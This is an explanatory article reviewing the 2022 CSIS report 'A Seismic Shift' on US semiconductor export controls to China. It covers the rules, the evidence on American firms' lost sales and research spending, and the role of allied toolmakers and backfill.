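# "A Seismic Shift": the 2022 CSIS report on the costs of US chip export controls

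## The report and the export controls it examined

*A Seismic Shift* is a short policy report on the limits that the United States placed in October 2022 on sales to China of advanced computer chips and the machines that make them. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published it a little over five weeks after the government announced the limits. Think Tank Alert's index of think-tank publications, *Articles for November 14, 2022* (2022), lists it under that date. Sujai Shivakumar, who directs the CSIS program Renewing American Innovation, wrote the report with Charles Wessner, who advises the program, and Thomas Howell, a trade lawyer who specializes in the semiconductor industry.

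"A Seismic Shift" argues that the new rules overturn the strategy behind decades of US export control and will probably be costly and disruptive for chip firms. It does not call for repeal, and it argues that the policy can succeed if allies join and if Washington sustains the effort for years and learns far more about the industry than it knew in 2022.

### How firms make a chip, and where the chain can break

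A modern chip packs tens of billions of transistors, or microscopic switches, onto each square inch of silicon. That is too many to draw by hand, so engineers use electronic design automation (EDA) software, which turns a description of what the chip should do into a blueprint of where every part goes. The three leading EDA companies, Synopsys, Cadence and Mentor Graphics, all have their headquarters in the United States, though the German firm Siemens owns Mentor. Many chip designers, including Nvidia and AMD, own no advanced factory and send their blueprints to a contract manufacturer such as TSMC in Taiwan. China's most advanced contract manufacturer is SMIC.

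The factory, or fab, builds the chip in layers on a disc of silicon. One machine lays down a thin film. Another prints the pattern for that layer with light, a step called lithography. A third etches away whatever the pattern leaves exposed, and inspection machines check for defects before the cycle begins again. An advanced chip goes through hundreds of steps. The industry names each generation of the process, called a node, in nanometers (nm), and smaller numbers mean more advanced chips. Most lithography uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. The newest machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes them. Under pressure from the first Trump administration, the Dutch government blocked exports of EUV machines to China. Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan supply much of the equipment for laying down and etching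 films, and the American firm KLA specializes in inspection.

A fab needs every one of these steps, so when only one or two firms in the world sell a good enough machine for a step, losing that machine stops production. Gregory Allen, who directed the AI Governance Project at CSIS, wrote in *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI* (2022) that every advanced fab in the world depends critically on US technology. This dependence continues after a fab buys the equipment, because the toolmakers' engineers often work inside the fab, adjusting and repairing the machines. A government with authority over a handful of companies can therefore keep new fabs from opening and gradually degrade the ones already running.

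### From a fixed gap to the largest possible lead

For about twenty-five years, the United States let China advance in chips as long as China stayed behind. In a speech on 16 September 2022, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, called this a "sliding scale", under which the United States aimed to stay a couple of generations ahead. He said this no longer suited the times and that the country "must maintain as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips.

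The sliding scale raised the limit on what China could buy whenever the frontier advanced, whereas Sullivan's doctrine keeps that limit fixed. Allen reported that the administration meant to hold its performance limits for AI chips constant, so that the gap with the frontier would widen each year. Some of the limits were below what Chinese firms could already do. SMIC was mass-producing chips at 14 nm, and the new rules cut off American supplies to that production line. Matthew Reynolds, another CSIS analyst, concluded in *Assessing the New Semiconductor Export Controls* (2022), as Allen did, that the government was trying to degrade China's existing chipmaking as well as stop its advance.

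The official purpose of the controls was military. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, said in its press release of 7 October 2022 that the rules would restrict China's ability to buy and make certain high-end chips with military uses. The rule as published in the Federal Register (2022) also cites weapons of mass destruction, human rights abuses and "military-civil fusion," China's policy of making civilian technology available to its armed forces.

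That policy is the main argument for a country-wide control, which covers sales to anyone in China, because a ban on military buyers alone does little if sellers cannot tell them from civilian ones. Allen cites the Obama administration's 2015 ban on Intel selling its Xeon processors to Chinese military supercomputer centers, including the National University of Defense Technology. Direct sales ended, but shell companies kept buying the chips, and the university kept building world-class supercomputers with them.

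Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell read the rules more broadly than BIS described them. They write that the measures are in effect meant to slow China's development drastically, if not freeze it. Lawyers at Gibson Dunn (2022) told clients much the same, describing an "effective embargo" on the means of making certain advanced chips and supercomputers. The limits on memory chips support this broader reading because one of the firms they affected most was Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), which Apple had been considering as an iPhone supplier.

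### Four objectives

The report relies on Allen for the policy's aims and for why there had to be four. In September 2022 the public learned that the Commerce Department had stopped Nvidia and AMD from selling their best AI chips to China. Critics objected that Chinese chip designers would gain the customers Nvidia lost and use the revenue to catch up. Allen thought this reasoning was sound and saw the October rules as the answer to it. The rules were meant to keep Chinese firms from designing rival chips with American software, Chinese fabs from making such chips with American machines, and Chinese toolmakers from building substitute machines with American components.

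The report condenses Allen's explanation of the controls into four bullet points, two of which lose detail. It says the objective for chip design was to block China's access to US design software. Allen's explanation is narrower. A presumption against selling that software already applied to roughly 28 Chinese chip design and supercomputing organizations on government lists. The October controls mainly added a way to enforce it, because even a designer with pirated software could no longer have a high-end AI chip manufactured abroad. On toolmaking, the report describes blocking the US-made chips that go into chipmaking machines, whereas Allen describes limits on American components of any kind on the government's control list.

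### What the rules restrict

The October 2022 controls took effect in stages, on 7, 12 and 21 October, according to Hogan Lovells (2022). BIS accepted public comments until 12 December, so the report describes rules that were still provisional. The figures below date from 2022, before BIS tightened the rules in October 2023 and again in December 2024.

The report does not give the limit's two conditions for chips. According to Allen's summary, a seller needed a license if a chip could both perform at least 300 trillion operations a second and exchange data with other chips at a rate of at least 600 gigabytes a second. The second condition exempted powerful chips for single machines, such as game consoles, but not those that data centers link together by the thousand to train AI models. The limit applied to every buyer in China, including American companies with data centers there.

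The limits on chipmaking tools work in two ways. BIS put the most advanced equipment under a country-wide control. For everything else, the test is what the Chinese fab produces. Orrick's *U.S. Expands China-Related Export Controls Regarding Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2022) lists the thresholds:

- logic chips, which do the computing, at 16/14 nm or below, or with "non-planar" transistors, which rise above the silicon surface instead of lying flat on it;
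- DRAM, a computer's short-term memory, at 18 nm or below;
- NAND, its long-term storage, with 128 layers or more.

The report gives the same numbers but applies them to the chips the equipment can make, whereas for most machines the license requirement depended on what the destination fab made. Under this rule, an ordinary etching machine needed a license if it was going to a 14 nm line, but not if it was going to a fab that made only 28 nm chips. In some circumstances, an exporter who did not know what the fab made also had to apply for a license. Orrick's lawyers noted that this shifts the burden of proof onto the seller.

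"A Seismic Shift" says that applications to send chipmaking items to China face a "presumption of denial," meaning that BIS starts from a refusal and the applicant has to overcome it. This is too sweeping. It is true of Chinese-owned fabs above the thresholds, but Allen points out that foreign-owned fabs in China needed licenses without facing that presumption. The difference mattered a great deal to Samsung and SK Hynix, the South Korean memory makers, which had invested heavily in Chinese plants.

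The rules also restrict "US persons," a legal term that includes citizens, permanent residents and American companies. "A Seismic Shift" says that BIS prohibited US engineers and scientists from helping China manufacture semiconductors, even when they work with tools that no export control covers. The report is right that the rule applied wherever the equipment came from, which was new, but it overstates the prohibition. The rule required a license, and it applied to support for fabs that make chips beyond the thresholds above. An American engineer could keep working at a Chinese plant known to make only older chips.

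The foreign direct product rule extends US authority to goods made abroad. The report describes it as covering products that *incorporate* US technology or software, which understates its reach. A commentary from the Center for a New American Security (2022) explains that the rule covers any advanced chip made even partly with American equipment. The chip itself doesn't have to contain anything American. Since all advanced fabs use US machines, a Taiwanese manufacturer needs permission from Washington to make a high-end AI chip for a customer in Shanghai.

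The report is most plainly wrong about the Unverified List, a register of foreign buyers whose good faith BIS has been unable to check. BIS added 31 Chinese organizations to it on the same day, and the report says that they lost the ability to receive *any* items under US export regulations. Allen correctly says that firms on the list lose only the use of license exceptions, the standing permissions that let some goods travel without an application. Suppliers can still sell to them. The stricter Entity List names foreign organizations that may receive listed goods only under a license, and Allen calls the Unverified List a sort of precursor to it. BIS also changed how it handles the Unverified List that day, and according to Allen, the change let the agency effectively block exports to any Chinese organization within 60 days.

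The report's list of features includes one item that was not in the rules, an executive order on American investment abroad that the administration was reportedly preparing. President Biden signed the order in August 2023, as Shivakumar and colleagues record in a later assessment, *Balancing the Ledger*.

### The first weeks

Lawyers at ArentFox Schiff (2022) warned clients to expect "total chaos for a while," and the reactions described in the report are consistent with that warning. Share prices of Asian chipmakers fell steeply. ASML reportedly told its US staff to stop serving Chinese customers while it worked out what the rules meant. Other foreign equipment suppliers began pulling support engineers out of Chinese fabs. Apple reportedly shelved its plan to buy memory from YMTC, and SK Hynix indicated that it might sell its memory plants in China.

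The Commerce Department soon gave TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix one-year licenses to continue operating in China despite the controls. According to the report, the companies took this as a "warning" more than an "olive branch." A year is short in an industry that plans its factories many years ahead. The rule on US persons affected individuals more abruptly. At least 43 senior executives at Chinese chip firms were American citizens, and the rule could force them to choose between their jobs and their citizenship or residence status.

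These reports show how far companies went to avoid breaking rules they did not yet understand. They are weaker evidence of lasting effects, because ASML's instruction was a precaution and SK Hynix had only raised the possibility of a sale.

### What the authors assert and what they pass on

*A Seismic Shift* is a policy essay that Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell based on press reports, interviews, officials' speeches, company statements and other analysts' work. It has no model or dataset and does not make its own estimate of what the controls would cost.

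"A Seismic Shift" itself calls the controls the most expansive such action in decades. It says that allied support is essential and that the US government is "arguably" short of the staff and knowledge to enforce the rules. It also says China faces major obstacles to catching up in the foreseeable future.

Most of the warnings about American business that "A Seismic Shift" reports come from firms, nearly all of them unnamed. They predict that lost sales will shrink their research budgets, that foreign customers will "design out" US technology to escape the rules, and that Chinese buyers will turn to other suppliers. The most pessimistic forecasts about whether the controls will slow China come from two industry figures, the chief executive of ASML and a former director of SMIC. The report sometimes presents predictions as facts. It says firms "point out" that the controls will hurt their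 research, for example, though this is a prediction by companies with sales to lose, and the report does not test it. The report also gives the opposing argument, that waiting for allies would have given China time to prepare and to divide them.

No published reply appears to name the report, but critics have challenged its arguments. The most direct challenge came from within CSIS, where *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* presented a study that found no harm to innovation.

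## Would lost sales in China weaken American chip research?

The main business objection in "A Seismic Shift" is that the October 2022 controls would leave American firms with less money for research. Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell relay this worry from chip companies in three sentences of their CSIS report. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. China is the largest market for American chips and chipmaking tools.
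2. The controls reduce American sales there.
3. American firms can't find other customers for what they would have sold.
4. Firms that earn less spend less on research.
5. Less research costs the United States its lead.

China was a huge market, and there is decent evidence that suppliers who lose Chinese customers struggle to replace them. There is much less evidence that lower revenue reduces their research.

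In *Collateral Damage*, a later CSIS paper on the domestic effects of the controls, Kirti Gupta, Chris Borges and Andrea Leonard Palazzi explain why revenue might matter so much. Chip firms spend heavily before they sell anything, and American ones spent nearly $50 billion on capital in 2022. A firm with higher sales can spread those costs over more chips, charge less and still have more left for research. Losing a large market reverses this. *Collateral Damage* calls the worst case a "death spiral", in which lower sales mean less research, which makes the firm less competitive and lowers its sales again.

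### The most that American chipmakers could lose

Gupta and her coauthors also give the figures for a rough upper bound. In 2022, China accounted for 31.4% of the world's chip purchases, and American firms held 53.4% of the Chinese market. Multiplying the two gives

0.314 × 0.534 ≈ 0.168,

so American sales to China made up about 17% of all chip sales in the world. American firms had roughly half of world sales, which means that about a third of their revenue was exposed. If foreign rivals had taken every one of those sales, the American share of the world market would have fallen from about 50% to about 33%.

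American firms' exposure to China was smaller two years later. According to *Decoupling Risks*, a November 2025 report from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, China accounted for 24% of world chip demand in 2024, and American firms still supplied 50.7% of the Chinese market after two years of controls. Those sales came to $77 billion, about 12% of world chip sales and about a quarter of American chip revenue. If the two sets of figures are comparable, most of the change came from China's smaller share of world demand.

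They could do so because the controls covered only a small part of what they sold. The limit on chips applied to the processors used in AI data centers, which are only one type of logic chip. ITIF estimates that logic chips of all types made up about 34% of Chinese chip demand, memory chips 26%, and analog chips, which handle signals such as sound and temperature, 13%. The October 2022 controls restricted the tools for making advanced memory in China, but American companies could still sell ordinary memory chips to Chinese phone makers.

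These percentages leave out chipmaking tools, which need a separate count. Applied Materials, Lam and KLA sell machines to fabs, and the fabs recover the cost in the price of their chips, so adding the two markets would count some money twice. The two industries' interests also conflict. When Lam sells an etching machine to a Chinese fab, the sale pays for research at Lam, but the fab may use the machine to take customers from an American chipmaker.

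### The threat from legacy chips

"A Seismic Shift" also reports a warning from American makers of legacy chips, which are made at older nodes and used in cars, appliances and many weapons. The companies complained that the controls would hurt their profits and do little to counter China's strength in the same products. China was investing heavily in legacy chips, and large exports of subsidized ones could take market share and profits from Western producers. Those producers would then have less to spend on research, even if they had never sold chips in China.

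China's chip subsidies are very large. The House Select Committee on the CCP, a bipartisan committee on competition with China, reported in October 2025 that China's main state chip fund had raised about $100 billion in three rounds. The committee also cites an estimate of $73 billion in direct state funding between 2014 and 2021. Much of this money came before the controls of October 2022, so the controls can't have started the subsidies. But they still allowed sales of tools for making older chips, and the committee says this has let China keep gaining market share in those chips.

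The committee proposes banning the sale of many more tools to China. This would help American makers of legacy chips at the expense of American toolmakers, so no policy on tools would satisfy all the firms whose concerns "A Seismic Shift" reports. Chinese chip companies still had only 4.5% of world chip revenue in 2024, according to ITIF. But legacy chips are cheap, so Chinese firms could do serious damage in that market without gaining much of the world's chip revenue.

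### What happened to the toolmakers' sales

The premise that the controls would reduce sales is easiest to check for toolmakers, because the committee obtained figures from all five leading ones. Their sales to China totaled $38 billion in their 2024 fiscal years, up 66% from 2022, and made up 39% of their combined revenue.

These figures imply that the five firms' sales to China were about $23 billion in 2022, or 25% of their revenue, and that their sales to the rest of the world then fell from roughly $69 billion to $59 billion. China therefore supplied all of the toolmakers' growth in the first two years of the controls, nearly the opposite of what the firms in "A Seismic Shift" feared.

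The main reason is that most tools remained legal to sell. The country-wide controls cover a few dozen types of machine, and a Chinese fab that made only older chips could keep buying the rest. The committee's leaders also believed that China was stockpiling equipment. If they were right, some of these sales replaced later ones, and the 2024 figure overstates what China will buy in a normal year.

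The total also includes ASML and Tokyo Electron, which faced looser rules than their American competitors, so it doesn't show that the American firms escaped harm. *Collateral Damage* cites a narrower figure from the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator. American exports of chipmaking tools to China fell about 8%, from $6.4 billion in 2022 to $5.9 billion in 2023. But this figure leaves out the machines that American companies build in other countries.

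Some toolmakers have said they could manage without China. When an interviewer asked KLA's chief executive, Rick Wallace, whether the 2022 controls made him worry about investment in Chinese fabs, he replied that "it doesn't matter that much", because KLA's customers would build somewhere else. Peter Wennink, then chief executive of ASML, predicted at most "a temporary hiccup" if China were shut out of growth altogether. They reason that demand for tools depends on how many chips the world needs, not on where the fabs are. If so, toolmakers could replace lost Chinese sales fairly easily. But executives have reasons to reassure investors, and also to alarm officials who are writing export rules. Wallace's and Wennink's predictions also remain untested, because China kept buying.

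More recent figures from Lam show why it helps to look at dollars as well as percentages:

| Quarter ending | Total revenue | China's share | Revenue from China | Revenue from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $5.32 billion | 43% | $2.3 billion | $3.0 billion |
| June 2026 | $6.72 billion | 26% | $1.7 billion | $5.0 billion |
| September 2026 | $8.22 billion | 35% | $2.9 billion | $5.3 billion |

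Over the year, China's share of Lam's revenue fell from 43% to 35%, but Lam's revenue there rose by about a quarter. The share fell because sales elsewhere grew by about three quarters, as chipmakers rushed to add capacity for AI. The first two totals come from the company's own results (Lam Research 2025, 2026). The third is from 24/7 Wall St.'s *Lam Research beat estimates but shares sold off after Q1 2027 filing* (2026), and the Chinese shares are from EconoTimes' *Lam Says U.S. Export Rules Limit China Revenue as Share Rebounds* (2026).

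Lam nonetheless told investors that US license requirements had already reduced its revenue from China and might reduce it further, as EconoTimes reported. This is compatible with the table, because sales can grow and still be lower than they would have been without the controls. The published figures can't show how much lower.

Chinese retaliation can also reduce American firms' sales. In May 2023, China restricted domestic purchases from Micron, the American memory maker, after what Gupta and her coauthors call a "dubious" security review. They think the restriction probably contributed to a 49% fall in Micron's revenue that fiscal year. It can't have been the main cause, because the fiscal year ended only about three months later. The longer-term loss may matter more, because Micron now intends to stop supplying server chips to China, according to ITIF.

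### What suppliers lose when BIS lists a customer

The best evidence that American suppliers can't easily replace Chinese customers comes from *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report by Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024, revised February 2025). They collected the dates on which BIS added Chinese organizations to the Entity List, the Unverified List or a list of military end users. Matching these organizations with their American suppliers gave them 250 events affecting the shares of 156 suppliers between 2010 and 2022.

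For each supplier, they estimated how its share price normally moved with the market, then measured how far it departed from that pattern after a listing. On average, the shares fell 2.5% relative to that pattern and stayed down for at least 20 trading days. That is a loss of $857 million for the average supplier, or about $130 billion across all 156 suppliers. The total combines losses from many years and covers suppliers in several industries, not only chips.

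They also compared the accounts of affected suppliers with those of similar firms that exported to China but had no listed customers. Revenue at the affected firms fell by 8.6% relative to the others, and employment fell by 6.6%. The affected suppliers ended relationships with Chinese customers, including unlisted ones, 50 to 75% more often, and formed 60 to 68% fewer new relationships in China. In the three years after a listing, they did not make up for this with new customers at home or in allied countries.

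These results support the premise that firms do not make up lost sales, at least for a few years. They give less support to the argument that losing those sales would weaken research. Crosignani and colleagues did not test research spending. Capital spending did not fall significantly, which they take as a sign that the firms' long-term investment opportunities had not changed much.

The estimated losses of revenue and jobs could be exaggerated because the economists left out 17 cases in which a later listing of the same customer hurt the supplier's share price more than the first one had. They report that including these cases gives similar but noisier results.

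A bigger problem is that the findings may not fully apply to the October 2022 controls. A listing usually cuts a supplier off from one customer, whereas the October controls restricted sales of certain products to a whole country. The company accounts in the study also end in 2022, too early to show much of the controls' effect.

*Collateral Damage*, by Gupta, Borges and Leonard Palazzi, wrongly dates the 2.5% drop in share prices, the $130 billion loss, and the falls in revenue and jobs from the announcement of 7 October 2022. The study behind these figures measures what happened after BIS listed particular customers, over more than a decade. This is clear from the notes to *The Anatomy of Export Controls* (2024), the researchers' summary for the New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics. BIS did add 31 Chinese organizations to the Unverified List on 7 October 2022, so some of the study's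 250 events may date from that day, but the average covers all of them.

*Collateral Damage* does give one figure specific to the October announcement. An index of the 30 largest American-listed chip companies fell by 8% afterwards and later recovered. The 8% is not adjusted for any other news that moved the market at the time.

### Did research spending fall?

Andreas Schumacher, then a visiting fellow at CSIS, tested the premise that the controls would reduce research spending in the CSIS study that found no harm to innovation. He took the 30 companies in the same chip index as of September 2024 and used their executives' statements to investors to identify which ones the controls had affected. He then compared each group's research spending in the two years before the October 2022 controls with the two years after. Spending rose 68% at the affected companies and 27% at the others.

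This rules out the simplest version of the warning, in which affected firms cut their research budgets. It does not show that the controls were harmless, let alone that they helped. The rules targeted AI chips and the machines for making advanced chips, and demand for these products rose sharply soon afterwards. As Schumacher points out, the controls therefore affected the same companies that gained most from the AI boom. Spending by unaffected companies doesn't show how much the affected ones would have spent without the controls.

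If the boom alone would have raised research spending at the affected firms by 80%, for example, a rise of 68% would mean that the controls had held research back. If the boom alone would have raised it by 60%, the same figure would suggest no harm. Schumacher's data can't distinguish between these cases. The choice of companies may also have biased the results upward, because a firm that had done badly since 2022 was less likely to be in the index in September 2024.

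His comparison for 2019 is more informative because there was no comparable AI boom at the time. In May of that year, the first Trump administration put Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, on the Entity List, which cut some American chip firms off from a major customer. Over the next two years, research spending rose by about 30% at both the affected and the unaffected firms, and patent filings rose by 21% at the affected firms and 12% at the others. The sample is small and involves only one customer, but the result fits the New York Fed finding on capital spending. Firms that lose Chinese customers seem to protect their long-term investments, at least for a few years.

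Schumacher suggests that the leading chip companies can lose some revenue without having to cut research because they have large market shares and large profits. Government subsidies may also have helped. The US CHIPS Act of August 2022 provided $52.7 billion for the industry, and Europe, Japan and South Korea had their own programs.

The boom has continued since the study. Applied Materials reported quarterly revenue of $10.41 billion in November 2026, 53% more than a year earlier, according to Morningstar's *Applied Materials Sales, Profit Climb on Semiconductor Demand* (2026). Lam has begun building another research laboratory in Oregon, according to its announcement, *Lam’s Oregon Lab Expansion Launches to Accelerate AI Chip Innovation*. The American toolmakers don't look short of money for research. But neither Schumacher nor the New York Fed economists had the data to show what would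 happen if AI spending slowed while the controls stayed in place.

### ITIF's model of a complete break

Trelysa Long argues in ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* that lost sales in China could still weaken American chip research. Long models a hypothetical full decoupling, in which American chipmakers lose all their sales in China, worth about $77 billion in the first year. These firms spent 17.7% of their revenue on research in 2024, so Long multiplies the lost revenue by that share and estimates that research spending would fall by about $14 billion, from a total of $56 billion. In the fifth year after the break, the firms' revenue would be about $84 billion lower than without it, and their research spending about $15 billion lower.

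ITIF says this is not an estimate of the effect of the existing controls, which it calls limited. Long also models milder cases. If American firms lost a quarter of their sales in China, they would lose about $19 billion in revenue and cut research spending by $3 billion in the first year. If they lost a tenth, which Long assumes for restrictions based on the Entity List, research spending would fall by a little over $1 billion.

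The model assumes that American firms find no new customers for the chips they can't sell in China, which the New York Fed study makes plausible in the short run. It also assumes that research stays at a constant share of revenue. Long calls this conservative, arguing that firms usually cut research by more than their revenue falls, but the evidence from 2019 suggests the opposite. The model can't be evidence that lower revenue reduces research, because it assumes this.

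Finally, Long assumes that the United States doesn't use the foreign direct product rule, so foreign companies are free to take over the lost American sales. They do so in proportion to their existing shares of each type of chip. South Korean firms gain the most, about $21 billion, and firms in Europe, Taiwan and Japan gain between $12 billion and $15 billion each. Mainland Chinese firms gain only about $9 billion.

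This matters for the final premise, that the United States loses its lead if it does less research. Five years after a full decoupling, the American share of the world chip market would be about 38% instead of 48%, while the Chinese share would be 7.5% instead of 6.3%. American companies would lose a lot of market share, but mostly to companies in allied countries, and Sullivan wanted to preserve a lead over China. The United States would do worse if Chinese firms took more of their home market than their 2022 shares suggest, which seems likely given how much Beijing spends on that goal.

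## Do the controls need allies and a better-equipped government?

If Japanese, South Korean and European companies take over the sales that American companies give up, as they do in ITIF's model, American firms lose money and China still gets the goods. This is why Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell, in their CSIS report, call allied support essential to the success of the October 2022 controls. They say the controls also need a US government that understands the chip industry well enough to enforce them.

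### Backfill and design-out

Backfill happens when a foreign supplier makes a sale that US rules forbid an American firm to make. Suppose Lam can't get a license to sell an etching machine to a Chinese fab that makes 14 nm chips. If Tokyo Electron sells the fab a comparable machine, the fab still makes its chips, and Tokyo Electron gets the revenue that Lam lost. Companies warned in 2022 that Chinese buyers would "revise their shopping lists."

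Design-out happens when a foreign firm removes US technology from its products so that US rules no longer apply to them. Suppose a German machine contains enough American parts to fall under US export rules. Its maker could switch to Japanese parts and then sell the machine to China without US permission. The American supplier would lose sales on every machine of that model, including those going to Taiwan or the United States. Design-out can therefore cost American firms more than backfill, although it takes longer. The firms in the CSIS report thought they could lose customers this way within a few years.

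Rasser and Wolf (2022) thought backfill could happen much faster, in *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls*, an article for the legal and security site Lawfare. Martijn Rasser directed the technology program at the Center for a New American Security, and Kevin Wolf had run export administration at the Commerce Department from 2010 to 2017. They supported the controls but thought Tokyo Electron and ASM International (ASMI), a Dutch toolmaker separate from ASML, could produce substitutes for the restricted American machines within months, and that Chinese fabs might have them as early as 2023.

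"A Seismic Shift" says that the blocked American equipment has no foreign alternative, but then relays a complaint from firms that some of the restricted technologies are widely available and that buyers can find other suppliers as needed. These claims probably describe different parts of the rules. Rasser and Wolf explain that BIS limited its list of restricted machines to those without a foreign-made alternative at the time. But American firms also needed a license to sell ordinary equipment to an advanced Chinese fab, and foreign competitors sold some of the same kinds of equipment. Even the listed machines would lack a foreign alternative only until a competitor built one.

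Foreign companies could also replace American services and parts. The rule on US persons did not stop a Japanese engineer at Tokyo Electron from repairing machines in an advanced Chinese fab. Rasser and Wolf note that the controls also did not stop shipments of foreign-made parts from outside the United States to Chinese toolmakers.

### The case for acting alone first

US officials admitted in October 2022 that no ally had committed to similar rules. They also said the controls "will lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us."

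According to "A Seismic Shift," defenders of the decision thought that waiting would be worse. They argued that allies were unlikely to agree quickly to such severe controls, and that long negotiations would have given China time to prepare and to try harder to divide the allies. They also thought the United States had the upper hand in 2022 and might not keep it.

Rasser and Wolf agree that the timing was right. The White House had been discussing restrictions on chipmaking tools with the Dutch and Japanese governments since Biden's inauguration in January 2021, and more than twenty months of talks had not produced a deal. Nvidia was also bringing out the H100, a much better AI chip than its predecessor. And by restricting American toolmakers first, the administration could show allies that it was willing to bear some of the cost.

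One objection is that the United States would have had more leverage later. The computation needed to train a leading AI model was doubling about every ten months. If that had continued for five years, training would have taken about 64 times as much computation, and losing access to the best chips would have hurt China more. Rasser and Wolf reply that nobody can forecast this reliably, that researchers had strong reasons to find methods that need less computation, and that Chinese developers could rent computing power abroad. I think the point about forecasting is fair, but renting abroad also weakened the controls that Washington imposed in 2022, so it counts against acting then as well as against waiting.

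The Dutch government had reasons to hesitate. It already blocked exports of EUV machines, which had long been on a control list that many governments share, and it was willing to stop exports to military users. But no such list covered the tools Washington now wanted to restrict, and the chips made with those tools go overwhelmingly into commercial products. Rasser and Wolf suspect the Dutch government saw the threat as too indirect.

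Dutch companies also had money at stake. China supplied about 16% of ASMI's $1.7 billion in revenue, and ASMI expected to lose 40% of its Chinese sales to the American rules alone, or about $110 million (6% of its revenue). ASML got nearly 15% of its revenue from China, where its sales had doubled between 2019 and 2021. Japan was more sympathetic to Washington but had no incentive to adopt similar controls unless the Netherlands did too.

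Some observers hoped that a "Ukraine effect" would overcome this reluctance. After Russia's invasion, the allies had quickly agreed on sanctions that would have been inconceivable a year earlier. Sullivan said these had forced Russia to use chips from dishwashers in military equipment. Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell doubted that this unity would extend to China. Shock at open aggression, concern for democratic values and an immediate threat to Europe's borders had united the allies against Russia, but they disagreed about how serious or urgent the threat from China was.

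Alan Estevez, the under secretary of commerce who led BIS, was more confident. He expected a deal with the key allies before foreign firms could develop equivalent technology to the American products. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the deal could take up to nine months.

### What the Netherlands and Japan agreed to

Estevez and Raimondo were roughly right about the timing. Japan's new controls took effect in July 2023 and the Dutch ones in September, nine to eleven months after the American announcement. Both governments restricted sales of certain advanced tools to all of China, much as the United States had.

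The larger problem was that, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP, no ally had matched the American limits on selling any tool or service to particular Chinese chip firms. The Dutch and Japanese rules for such firms covered only specified tools.

Chinese buyers adapted to the Dutch export controls by ordering more of an older ASML machine. In late 2023 the Dutch government restricted exports of ASML's three most advanced DUV immersion machines, which print finer patterns by putting water between the lens and the silicon. Most Chinese fabs could still buy an older model, the NXT:1980i. Chinese orders for it nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, while orders for two of the newer models fell to zero. China's share of the immersion machines ASML sold rose from 26% in 2022 to 70% in 2024.

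The buyers said they wanted the older machines for older chips, and the NXT:1980i is useful for making 28 nm chips. It can also make 7 nm chips, though less efficiently. The committee suspects that some fabs were diverting these machines to advanced production, but its sales figures can't show how many.

In December 2024, the United States extended the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking tools made abroad. The rule can cover any foreign tool that contains a chip made with American technology or software. Nearly every complex tool contains such a chip, so a toolmaker can't easily avoid the rule by replacing American parts. But BIS exempted 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, which had their own country-wide controls. The rule therefore affected tools made in places such as South Korea, Malaysia and Israel, but not most of what ASML and Tokyo Electron shipped from their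 home countries.

### Who sold to restricted Chinese firms

The best test of the warning about backfill is the House Select Committee on the CCP's comparison of sales to "restricted" Chinese companies. The committee calls a firm restricted if it is on the Entity List, the Pentagon's list of companies it links to China's military, or a third US list that limits American investment. Selling to a restricted firm was not necessarily illegal, and the committee does not accuse any toolmaker of breaking the law.

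Between 2022 and 2024, sales by Applied Materials, Lam and KLA to firms that were restricted at the time fell by 56%, to $786 million. Sales by ASML and Tokyo Electron to such firms more than tripled, to $2.98 billion and $1.23 billion. These figures imply that the American companies sold about $1.8 billion to restricted firms in 2022 and the foreign ones less than $1.4 billion. By 2024, the foreign companies were selling more than five times as much as the American ones, and restricted firms were buying more in total.

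This supports the diagnosis in "A Seismic Shift," but the size of the effect is uncertain. Washington kept adding firms to its lists, so a foreign toolmaker's sales to restricted firms could rise even if it sold the same amount to the same customers. Most of the foreign total is ASML's, and ASML has no serious American competitor in lithography, so its sales helped restricted fabs keep running but did not replace American sales. Tokyo Electron competes directly with all three American companies, so its $1.23 billion is the more relevant figure for backfill.

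The American companies also found other customers in China. The committee made a second calculation that counts every firm restricted by February 2025, even if the sale came before the restriction. It gives these shares of worldwide revenue in 2024:

| Toolmakers | Sales to firms already restricted at the time | Sales to firms restricted by February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Two of the three American firms | 2% | 20% |
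| ASML and Tokyo Electron | 9% | 19% |

By the broader measure, the American and foreign companies depended on these customers about equally. The clearest case is Lam, whose sales to firms that were already restricted fell by about $900 million between 2023 and 2024, while its sales to the broader group rose by $2 billion. The committee thinks newer Chinese companies were taking over the role of the restricted ones. If so, some of the goods reached China's chip industry through new Chinese buyers, without a foreign supplier.

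### Narrower controls or wider ones

Firms in the CSIS report wanted more precise controls, because a ban on something that foreign competitors also sell mostly hurts the American seller. The committee sees the same problem but recommends much wider controls. It wants the allies to match American rules, and it wants the rules to cover all of China so that a restricted firm can't buy through an unrestricted one.

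Its main proposal would cover every tool that can process 300 mm silicon wafers, the size advanced fabs use. It would also cover ASML's older immersion machines, important components and servicing by foreign engineers. The committee would first offer the allies incentives such as lower tariffs and joint investment. If these failed, it would apply the foreign direct product rule to the allies' tools, which would in practice end their exemption.

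The two sides disagree mainly about whether Washington can get its allies to join the controls. If it can't, wider controls will cost American firms more sales without denying China much, and the firms are right to want narrower ones. If it can, allied companies will largely stop filling the gap left by American suppliers. Compulsion may work in the short run, since toolmakers can't quickly stop using chips made with American technology. But it also gives foreign companies a stronger reason to eliminate that technology, and Rasser and Wolf considered products free of American content a realistic long-term risk.

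### The MATCH Act

A bipartisan group in Congress introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in April 2026. The bill seeks to force allies to follow US rules, according to Reuters' *Dutch PM calls proposed US curbs on chipmaking exports to China* (2026).

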